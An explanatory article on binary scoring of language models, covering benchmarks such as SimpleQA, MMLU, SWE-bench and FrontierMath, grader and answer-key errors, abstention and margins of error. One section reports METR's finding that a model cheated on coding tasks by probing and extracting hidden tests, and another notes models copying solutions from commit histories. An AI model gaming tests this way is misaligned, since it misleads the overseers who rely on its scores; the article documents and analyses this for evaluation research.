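# Right-or-wrong scoring of language models: how it works, why it is the default, and what it does to post-training

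## What binary scoring means and what it is used for

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large ones. Developers and outside researchers mostly test what a model knows and can do by asking it questions whose answers they already have. They give 1 for a right response and 0 for any other, and the model's score is the average over all the questions. This method is called binary scoring. Most of the dispute about it arises because "I don't know" earns the same 0 as a wrong answer.

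### Training stages, tests and marks

A model learns in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus, for example by giving "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". Post-training is all the later training that turns the pre-trained model into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning on sample conversations and reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a high numerical reward more likely. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tests open models at successive points in post-training: after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimisation (training on pairs of responses, one marked as better) and at release.

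A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions. A typical one asks which Dutch footballer scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer key holds the reference answer to each question, here Wout Weghorst. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), two hired trainers independently answered each question, and the company kept only the questions on which they agreed. It estimates that about 3% of the items are still faulty. The grader compares each response with the key and assigns the mark. SimpleQA uses a language model with written instructions as its grader, while other benchmarks use a string match, a suite of software tests or a person.

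OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports SimpleQA results for gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Its accuracy, the share of all questions it answered correctly, was 22%. Its error rate, the share of all questions it answered wrongly, was 26%. The other 52% of its responses were abstentions, which give no specific answer. Its coverage, the share of questions it attempted, was therefore 48%.

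A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it confidently gave three different wrong titles. OpenAI treats the error rate on SimpleQA as the rate of hallucination. This is workable for short questions with a carefully checked answer key, but an answer marked 0 is not always a hallucination. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a string match can fail a valid answer because the key lacks that wording. Hallucinations also include errors that a factual quiz doesn't test, such as a summary that contradicts the document the user supplied.

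Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence. OpenAI measured calibration in two ways. It asked models to state a percentage confidence with each answer, and it asked them the same question 100 times to check whether the more frequent answers were more often right. On the first measure, its 2024 models consistently stated more confidence than their accuracy justified. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much, for example if it states 30% confidence in every answer and gets 30% of them right.

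### The rule, and ten questions

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the rule a formal statement. For a question $c$, let $R_c$ be the set of plausible responses and $A_c$ the subset of them that abstain. A grader $g_c$ assigns a number to each response in $R_c$. It is binary if the numbers it assigns are exactly 0 and 1, and if

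$$g_c(r) = 0 \quad \text{for every } r \in A_c.$$

Accuracy on a benchmark of $n$ questions is the mean of these marks, where $r_i$ is the model's response to question $c_i$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_{c_i}(r_i).$$

The sum runs over all $n$ questions, including those the model declined. Every response is right, wrong or an abstention, so accuracy, error rate and abstention rate add up to 1, and coverage is accuracy plus error rate. Binary scoring reports only accuracy and counts wrong answers and abstentions the same way.

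Whether scoring is binary depends on the points awarded, not the grader's labels. SimpleQA's grader labels responses "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", but reporting only the proportion correct makes the scoring binary. Under the definition, "I don't know" can also be an answer rather than an abstention. Some questions in the Bias Benchmark for QA, a test of social prejudice, describe two people near a crime and ask which of them did it, when the text doesn't give enough information to tell. The key gives "unknown" as the right answer, so that response earns 1.

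On a hypothetical ten-question test, Model A gets six right and abstains on four. Model B also gets six right but answers the other four incorrectly. Model C gets seven right and three wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Error rate | Coverage | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% | 40% | 100% | 60% |
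| C | 7 | 3 | 0 | 70% | 30% | 100% | 70% |

C has the highest accuracy, and A and B tie. But someone who acted on B's answers would be misled four times in ten, and someone who acted on A's would never be misled. Whether C is better than A depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which accuracy doesn't measure. Someone who checks every answer anyway may prefer C because it gets one more right, while someone looking up a drug dose may prefer A because C also gets three wrong.

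C may not know more than A. Suppose each question is multiple-choice with four options. If A guessed at random on the four questions it left blank, it would on average get one right and three wrong, which is the same as C's record.

The SimpleQA benchmark was designed to show this difference. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced it, pairs accuracy with "correct given attempted", the share of right answers among the questions the model tried, and combines the two in an F-score, their harmonic mean. The invented models' F-scores are 0.75 for A, 0.70 for C and 0.60 for B, so A moves to the top. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which describes Google's cleaned-up, 1,000-question version of the benchmark, keeps the same F-score.

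Real models differ in this respect by more than the invented ones. By accuracy alone, the older OpenAI model o4-mini is slightly better on SimpleQA than gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 24% right compared with 22%. But o4-mini abstained on only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. Over 4,326 questions, it gave about 90 more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini and about 2,100 more wrong ones. Among the questions each model attempted, o4-mini was right on roughly 24% and gpt-5-thinking-mini on roughly 46%.

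One response to the problem is to remove the abstentions. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the benchmark itself, and its *SimpleQA Verified* page reports the proportion of correct answers because that is easier to interpret than an F-score. When the models were given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, against 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the differences in accuracy were due in large part to how readily each model guessed. Since 27 August 2026 Epoch AI has added an instruction that there is no penalty for a wrong answer and that the model should give its single best guess. Across the models it tested again, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. With nearly every question answered, accuracy is a much fairer comparison of what models can recall, but it indicates almost nothing about what they do when a user asks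 a hard question and nobody has urged them to guess.

### Why the method belongs to the period after pre-training

Pre-training uses a different measure, the prediction loss. This is the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over text $x$ from the corpus, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability the model gives to $x$. Suppose a sentence in the corpus gives somebody's birthday, and treat the date as one prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that gives the printed date a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.7. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 days has a loss of 5.9. A model that puts nearly all its probability on another date, and only one in a million on the printed one, has a loss of 13.8.

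Developers can compute the loss on any text without knowing whether the text is true. As OpenAI notes, the pre-training corpus has no labels that mark statements as true or false. If the corpus contains a false birthday, a model gets a low loss by predicting the false birthday. The loss also depends on spelling, style and how common a phrase is, none of which affects whether an answer is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, gives the extreme example of a model that always outputs "I don't know". This model makes no factual errors, but it fails completely at the task of pre-training, which is to match the distribution of the text.

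Confidence also affects the two measures differently. The prediction loss rises steeply when a model puts almost all its probability on the wrong text. If a model regularly gave too much probability to the responses it rates most likely, scaling that probability down would lower the loss, so training tends to remove the excess. Mainly for this reason, Kalai and colleagues expect pre-trained models to be calibrated, at least in a weak sense. A binary grader receives only the finished response, so a right answer earns 1 whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%, and a wrong answer earns 0 at any level of confidence.

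After post-training, prediction loss on ordinary text is no longer the natural test of a model. A user who asks an assistant for a date wants the right date, so testing the assistant requires an answer key and a grader to decide what counts as right. Researchers can also score pre-trained models this way, and OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions both before and after reinforcement learning. For a pre-trained model, these scores are an external check on pre-training, which still minimises prediction loss.

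### Three uses of the score

Benchmark scores are most visible in model cards, the documents developers publish with a release, and on leaderboards, which rank models by score. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included results on tests of graduate-level science, repairs to real software and competition mathematics.

Developers also use scores to choose between versions of a model before release. Kalai and colleagues write that scores are in effect optimised throughout development, including in the selection of data, architectures and algorithms. Their account is plausible, and several of them did the work at OpenAI, where they were well placed to know the practice. A team that chose between models A and C by accuracy would release C, with its three wrong answers, so the score would affect the behaviour the public gets without changing either model.

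In training, the model attempts a question, a grader marks the final answer 1 or 0, and the mark serves as a binary reward that makes responses like the successful ones more likely. Binary scoring by definition does not separate abstentions from errors, so a reward can take only two values and still not be binary in this sense. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) is a borderline case. It calls its reward binary, but the reward is 1 for either a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty, and 0 only for an incorrect answer.

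### Preference votes and quality scales

Post-training also relies on other kinds of judgement. In preference voting, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. There is no answer key, and the winner may be a poor answer that beat a worse one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of post-training, typically learns a reward from many such choices, while direct preference optimisation trains on the pairs without that intermediate step. A voter can prefer "I don't know" to a wrong birthday, a distinction that binary scoring does not allow, but a voter who does not know the birthday may instead prefer the confident wrong date. Kalai and colleagues count both training methods among those that have reduced hallucinations, particularly common misconceptions.

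A graded quality scale rates each response on its overall merit. In WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, language models score responses from 1 to 10. Such a scale allows partial credit, but whether an honest abstention benefits depends on how the instructions describe the scores. WildBench's instructions assign 3 to 4 to a response that does not help the user solve the problem in a meaningful way, and 5 to 6 to a fair response with some faults, such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer from this wording that "I don't know" may score below an answer that contains a fabrication.

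## How an answer is marked right or wrong

A model's response goes through several steps before it gets a 0 or 1, and an error at any step can change the mark.

### From prompt to mark

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes how answers are marked. The model receives the problem, the type of answer it should return and a page of instructions. It can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short Python function that returns the final value, often an integer or an algebraic expression. A model that has used 660,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) has to submit in its next message, and the conversation ends at 1,000,000 tokens. The grader runs the function, which has 30 seconds to finish, and checks the value. The prompt also states that a correct answer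 scores 1 point and an incorrect or missing answer scores 0.

The mark depends only on the final answer. A model gets 0 if it reasons correctly through a long problem but makes a mistake in the last line, and it gets 1 if it guesses the right integer.

In FrontierMath, the model submits its answer separately from its reasoning. On many other benchmarks, a program has to extract the final answer from the text of the response. The prompt may ask the model to finish with a line such as "Answer: B", and the extractor then searches for that pattern. If the model words its conclusion differently, the extractor can extract the wrong answer. For example, an extractor that takes the last capital letter from "The answer is B, because the date rules out C" returns C, so the correct response gets 0.

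Extraction can also remove a model's expressions of uncertainty. In *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from a model's prompt into its parameters, the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, but not the whole response. If an extractor reduced "Possibly 1816, but I don't know" to "1816", such a judge would receive a definite answer with no sign of the uncertainty.

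### Kinds of grader

There are two ways to mark a multiple-choice question. The evaluator can take the option letter to which the model gives the highest probability. If the model gives A 0.2, B 0.5, C 0.2 and D 0.1, its answer is B. This method always yields an answer, so the model cannot abstain. Alternatively, the model writes a reply and the grader reads the letter from it. The model can then write "I don't know", which earns 0. The order of the options can affect the probabilities, so Moon averages over both orders when reading a model's confidence from two option letters.

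Exact match is common for short factual answers. A program normalises the response and the answer key, typically by converting both to lower case and removing punctuation and articles, then checks whether they are identical. "The Eiffel Tower." matches "eiffel tower", but "Tour Eiffel" fails unless the key lists it as an alternative.

Exact matching would also mark 1.5 wrong when the key has 3/2, so a grader for mathematics has to test whether two expressions have the same value. Computer algebra software can do this by subtracting one from the other and checking that the result is 0. Kalai and colleagues note that many benchmarks use a language model for this comparison.

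Programming benchmarks run the model's code against tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how this works in SWE-bench. A model receives a code repository and the description of a real problem from the code-sharing site GitHub, and has to write a patch that fixes it. Suppose a function for computing averages crashes on an empty list. One set of tests would call the function with an empty list, which fails on the original code and passes once the fault is fixed. A second set would check that the rest still works, for example that the average of 2 and 4 is still 3. The model can't see either set. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, so a patch that fixes the crash but breaks something else gets 0.

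A language model can judge free-text answers. It receives the question, the key, the response and written instructions. It can accept "Weghorst, who scored twice" when the key is "Wout Weghorst", a response that a string match would reject.

### SimpleQA's three grades

SimpleQA's designers chose questions that would be easy to grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* lists the rules for the trainers who wrote the questions. Each question had to have a single answer, so a trainer had to ask "which city" rather than "where", and the answer could not change over time. The question also had to be answerable at the end of 2023, and the designers kept it only if the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites. To make the test hard, trainers had to discard any question that four OpenAI models all answered correctly.

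The judge, a ChatGPT model, then returns one of three grades. A response is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even if the contradiction is hedged. It is not attempted if it leaves out some or all of the reference answer but contradicts nothing. On the question about the Dutch goalscorer, "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect because it adds a false name. "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is also incorrect. Advice to look the answer up online counts as not attempted.

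The instructions also distinguish between leaving out part of an answer and expressing uncertainty about it. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" alone is marked "incorrect". A response that names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other child is marked "not attempted".

Headline accuracy treats wrong answers and unattempted questions the same way. *SimpleQA Verified* reports an accuracy of 19.2% for Claude Opus 4 and 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4 gave wrong answers to only about 16% of the questions and did not attempt 64.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave wrong answers to about 44%. On the questions each model attempted, their accuracy was nearly the same, at 54.1% and 55.9%. Claude Opus 4 probably attempted the questions it found easier, so this similarity does not mean that the two models know equally much.

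When evaluators report errors separately, the error rate depends on how they distinguish errors from abstentions. Under SimpleQA's original instructions, a response that lists three possible pairs of names for Obama's daughters, one of them right, is incorrect. The revised instructions in *SimpleQA Verified* class nearly the same response as not attempted, because it does not commit to any pair. This change lowers the error rate but leaves accuracy the same.

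*KoSimpleQA* (2025), which describes a Korean benchmark of the same type, shifts the boundary between incorrect and not attempted in the other direction. Its developers found that the judge graded responses as not attempted too often. Their instructions count a response as incorrect if it invents a reason for not knowing, such as that no clear records exist. *SimpleQA Verified*, however, lists "I cannot find any information" as an example of a response that is not attempted. The two wordings are similar, and a model that often uses such phrases could have quite different error rates under the two sets of instructions.

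### Yes-or-no criteria for long answers

A summary or medical advice has no single reference answer. One solution is a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that the grader applies one at a time. Kalai and colleagues quote an example from IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions. The prompt asks for a summary of a Wikipedia page in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. A response with 340 words, no commas and two highlighted sections meets two of the three criteria. It scores 0 if the benchmark requires all three, or two-thirds if the benchmark gives credit for each.

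A short program can check criteria like these by counting, although Kalai and colleagues describe IFEval's graders as language models. None of the three criteria tests whether the summary is true. A summary full of invented facts could meet all three, while the answer "I don't know" meets only the one about commas.

OpenAI's HealthBench uses rubrics written by physicians for conversations about health. The criteria are worth different numbers of points, and some carry negative points for undesirable content, so a rubric of this kind can deduct points for a false statement. The grader still answers yes or no to each criterion, but the total score is not binary.

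### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, even a perfect grader gives the wrong mark. OpenAI's estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty comes from a check on 1,000 randomly chosen questions. A third trainer answered them, and the judge marked 56 of the answers incorrect. The researchers examined all 56 and found that the judge was wrong in 15 cases. In another 13, the trainer had given an incomplete answer or contradicted the source they cited. The other 28, or 2.8% of the sample, were due to problems with the data. For example, one question asked when an exhibition had displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the car had been there in both 2014 and 2015.

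Google's researchers found a higher rate of faulty questions when they prepared *SimpleQA Verified*. They checked the answer keys of 1,218 questions against the reference pages and the answers of models that could search the web. They removed 145 questions, about 12%, because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. One likely reason the rate was higher is that they had already favoured questions that three leading models all answered incorrectly. When a key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so selecting hard questions also tends to select faulty ones.

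The most detailed audit of an answer key is of MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) describes how 14 experts examined 100 random questions from each subject. They checked whether each question's wording and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the key named that option. More than 9% of the sampled questions had a fault. The researchers estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions do.

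Faults are much more common in some subjects than in others. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had one, and roughly a third had the wrong option listed as correct in the key. In one formal logic question, the key lists $(F \wedge L) \wedge \neg C$ as correct and $F \wedge L \wedge \neg C$ as incorrect, although the two formulas are equivalent. The experts didn't always agree on whether a question had an error. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic.

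Gema and colleagues also found that rankings changed when they counted only the questions without errors. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first, but it had originally scored 0.57 against the leaders' 0.60, and only about 43 questions remained, each worth more than two percentage points. Some of the other changes are too large for wrong answer keys to explain. In human sexuality, GPT-4's score fell from 0.91 to 0.43 while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 0.37 to 0.94, and most of the other models gained only a few points. Refusals or a failure to extract answers in one of the two runs seem more likely causes. The evidence that MMLU has many faulty questions is much stronger than the evidence about which model is best without them.

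Few people can check the key to a research-level mathematics problem, so errors in hard benchmarks can go unnoticed for longer. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. On a faulty problem, a model could have received 0 for a correct answer, or 1 for making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

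### Tests that reject correct solutions

Tests for code have a similar weakness. A bug usually has several good fixes, but the tests come from a project that adopted one of them, so they may reject the others. OpenAI tried to address this in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems. It kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that this set was no longer good enough. At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 independent runs. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

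OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, which is where bad tests are most likely to be, so this is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The audit found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and does not show how many of the 362 problems it did not cover are flawed. If the tests on those 82 problems rejected every correct solution that differed from the original fix, a model that solved every problem in its own way would score at most 84%. A model could score higher by producing the particular fix the tests accept, perhaps because it had seen the fix in training. OpenAI also describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or their solutions are in training data.

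OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. The public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which would be roughly 220 of the 731. The company withdrew its recommendation.

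A separate audit gives some support to this result. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a user who examined the entire set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Some of the tests require a class (a named unit of code) to have the exact name the original programmers gave it, which the model has no way to know. The two estimates differ, as one might expect when reviewers have to decide how vague a task must be to count as broken. Even the lowest figure is larger than the gaps that often separate leading models' scores.

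Bad tests lower scores, but other faults raise them by letting models pass without solving the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro. It had found that some models copied the solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every past change to the code.

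### Errors by language-model judges

On short factual answers, language-model judges agree closely with people. In what they call an informal check, SimpleQA's designers read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the judge on two.

Moon made a more careful comparison on short trivia questions. Moon labelled the replies without knowing which model wrote them or how the graders had marked them, and a Claude model served as a second rater. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the study's main judge, a model from the Qwen family, agreed with the final labels 97.1% of the time. A second judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, agreed 95.4% of the time, and a string-matching program 83.8%. Since one of the raters was itself a language model, the labels may share some of the judges' mistakes, but this is unlikely to account for the 13-percentage-point gap between the main judge and the string-matching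 program. Using the string-matching program instead of the main judge changed the verdict on two of the study's pre-specified hypotheses.

A judge that is rarely wrong can still cause many of a strong model's recorded failures. In the check on SimpleQA's key, the judge wrongly failed 15 of 1,000 answers (1.5%), but those 15 made up 27% of all the answers marked incorrect because the third trainer answered most questions correctly. As models approach a perfect score on a benchmark, mistakes by the judge or in the key account for a growing share of the answers marked wrong.

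The judge's errors also follow patterns. *SimpleQA Verified* looked for them by having the judge grade each response ten times, with a setting that made its output more variable, and then reading the responses on which the grades disagreed most. The judge was inconsistent when a response added correct but unnecessary detail, gave an approximate number, or deflected the question without clearly declining to answer.

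The original instructions were also inconsistent about approximate numbers. They required a number to be right to the last significant figure of the key, yet one of their own examples accepts 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73. Google's researchers replaced this rule with an explicit range for each question. Counts up to 50 generally have to be exact, numbers up to about 10,000 can be off by roughly 1%, and larger ones by roughly 5%. One question asks for "the exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the key gives 2,111,578. A response of 2,111,532 was wrong under the old instructions but is right under the new ones, which accept anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. Introducing ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, with no change to the model.

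Some grading errors favour a particular style of answer. Kalai and colleagues report that judges sometimes accept long mathematical responses that are wrong. This is worse than a random error of the same size, because a developer who chooses models by score would tend to pick one that writes long, wrong answers.

A judge can also fail to return a usable grade. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) records the response as not attempted when this happens. The judge's failure then counts as an abstention by the model, so a correct answer can receive no credit.

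### Passing the tests by cheating

Even when the answer key is correct and the tests work, evaluators may have to decide whether a passing answer should count. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that a task's length is the time a person needs for it, and that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

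METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

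METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, but the highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest because each row defines "right" differently. METR usually counts cheating as failure, so an answer is right only if the model reached it within the rules. This suits someone who wants to know whether the model will do a job as asked, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting the cheating runs as successes makes any answer right if it passes the tests, and so treats skill at finding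 the hidden tests as skill at the task. Leaving the runs out avoids the choice, but it left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

The disagreement over which of these figures to use is about what the task required, so a more accurate grader would not settle it. Clearer instructions might help a little, since METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often models cheat. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

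## How the marks become one headline score

Accuracy is the average of the marks. On a test of 198 questions, each question is worth about half a percentage point, and a model with 99 right answers scores 50%. A trivial question counts as much as a very hard one. The average also doesn't show which questions the model got right, so two models could both score 50% with no right answers in common.

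The score also depends on luck. Different questions would have produced a somewhat different score, and running the same questions again might too, because models generate their words partly at random. The score is therefore only an estimate, even if the answer key and grader are faultless.

### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger set that could have been on it. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the observed score and the score the model would get on that larger set. For marks of 0 and 1, with accuracy $a$ on $n$ questions, it is

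$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

GPQA Diamond, a widely used test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions. At 50% accuracy the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/198}$, or about 3.6 percentage points. At 96% it is about 1.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from 43% to 57% for a score of 50% and from about 93% to 99% for a score of 96%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

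The standard error formula becomes unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A model that answers all 198 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, but a model with a true accuracy of 99% would get a perfect score about one time in seven.

It also fails when questions are related. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. A model that can't solve a problem in one language will probably fail it in others, so the test contains less information than 2,500 separate problems would. When Miller corrected for this using results from Anthropic models, the standard error rose from 0.9 to 1.6 points on MGSM and tripled on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

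Two models usually take the same test, which makes it easier to tell them apart. Suppose model X gets 120 of the 198 questions right and model Y gets 110, a difference of 5 points. If an evaluator treats the scores as separate measurements, the standard error of the difference is also about 5 points, and the lead could easily be chance. Suppose also that the models were both right or both wrong on 178 questions, while X alone was right on 15 and Y alone on 5. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from these question-by-question differences, which reduces it to about 2.2 points and gives a 95% interval of 0.7 to 9.4 points for X's lead. A table of headline scores leaves out the results needed for this calculation.

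Small tests can still detect only large differences. In one of Miller's worked examples, two models each answer 198 questions once. The smallest true difference the comparison would detect four times out of five is 13.2 points, or 7.5 points if each model answers every question ten times. Even if the answers had no randomness, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 970 questions. These figures assume question difficulty is evenly spread. When both models score near 96%, marks vary less and a test can detect smaller differences.

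Miller found in 2024 that most reports of question-and-answer tests had no error bars. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, a leaderboard for a benchmark of 2,700 very difficult questions, is an exception. A model's rank is one plus the number of significantly better models, meaning those whose 95% intervals lie entirely above its own. This rule is cautious enough that X and Y would share a rank, although the paired comparison separates them.

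Newer guidance comes from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *New Report*, which introduced the publication AI 800-3 in February 2026, distinguishes between two things a score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. If a model always gets the same 99 of 198 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, with no uncertainty, but the estimate of its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 3.6 points. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone choosing a model for work usually cares about questions that aren't on the test, so the margin of error for generalized accuracy is normally the relevant one.

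NIST also tried a statistical model that estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. On results from 22 language models, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it needs more assumptions. On GPQA Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had chosen. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a separate NIST draft about how to run automated benchmarks.

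### What guessing earns

A model that knows nothing doesn't score 0 on a multiple-choice test. With $k$ options, random guessing earns $1/k$ on average, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. To correct for this, suppose a model knows the answers to a share $q$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected accuracy is $a = q + (1-q)/k$, and solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

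Correcting for guessing lowers a score of 60% to 47% on questions with four options and to 20% on questions with two. The correction doesn't change the ranking on a test where every question has the same number of options, because it widens all the gaps between scores by the same factor. It increases the standard error by that factor too, from 3.6 to 4.7 points for the model at 50% on four-option questions.

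The chance floor matters most for weak results. On 198 four-option questions, blind guessing produces a score between about 19% and 31% in 95 cases out of 100, so a score of 30% is little evidence of knowledge. The correction is also crude, because models can have partial knowledge. If a model could rule out two of the four options on every question and guessed between the others, it would score 50%, and its corrected score would be about 33%, as if it knew a third of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest. The correction also doesn't remove the advantage of guessing over abstaining; that requires deducting points for wrong answers.

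According to DT Next's *Eliza alert*, a multiple-choice question for Humanity's Last Exam went on to human reviewers only if leading models did worse on it than random guessing. About a quarter of the benchmark is multiple choice, so if those questions had five options each, guessing would still earn about 5% overall.

### Several attempts at the same question

A model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *SoftwareGym* (2026) reports three runs of ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro on the same 244 computer tasks, with scores of 72.6%, 70.1% and 68.5%. Evaluators can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the marks. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the score's variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third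 comes from the choice of questions. Ten answers to each of 198 questions therefore leave more variance than one answer to each of 1,980 questions.

Evaluators can also combine the attempts in ways that measure something different from average accuracy. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. A majority vote takes the most common answer and marks only that one. The strictest measure, which some papers write as pass^k, requires all $k$ attempts to be right. If a model is right on a question with probability $p$, and its attempts are independent, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$ and pass^k is $p^k$. For five attempts at a question with only one tempting wrong answer, the results are:

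| Right on a single attempt | At least one of five | Majority vote of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | 32% | 1% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% | 8% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 94% | 33% |

Voting helps on questions where the right answer is the model's most common one and hurts where it isn't.

These measures can distinguish models that have the same average. Suppose one model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, while another has a 50% chance of being right on every question. Both average 50%. Over five attempts, the consistent model scores 50% on both pass@5 and pass^5, while the inconsistent one scores 97% on pass@5 and 3% on pass^5. NIST found a smaller difference in consistency between two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. The models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", but their results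 on a given question were more consistent in the penguin task.

Pass@k became well known through Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 Python problems known as HumanEval. They generated $n = 200$ programs for each problem, counted the number $c$ that passed the tests, and estimated pass@k by averaging this quantity over the problems:

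$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ programs drawn at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If 3 of 10 programs are right, 21 of the 252 possible draws of 5 contain no right program, so the estimate is $1 - 21/252$, or about 92%. Putting the observed success rate of 30% into $1-(1-p)^k$ would give 83%. Chen and colleagues warn against this shortcut because it is biased and gives too low a result on average.

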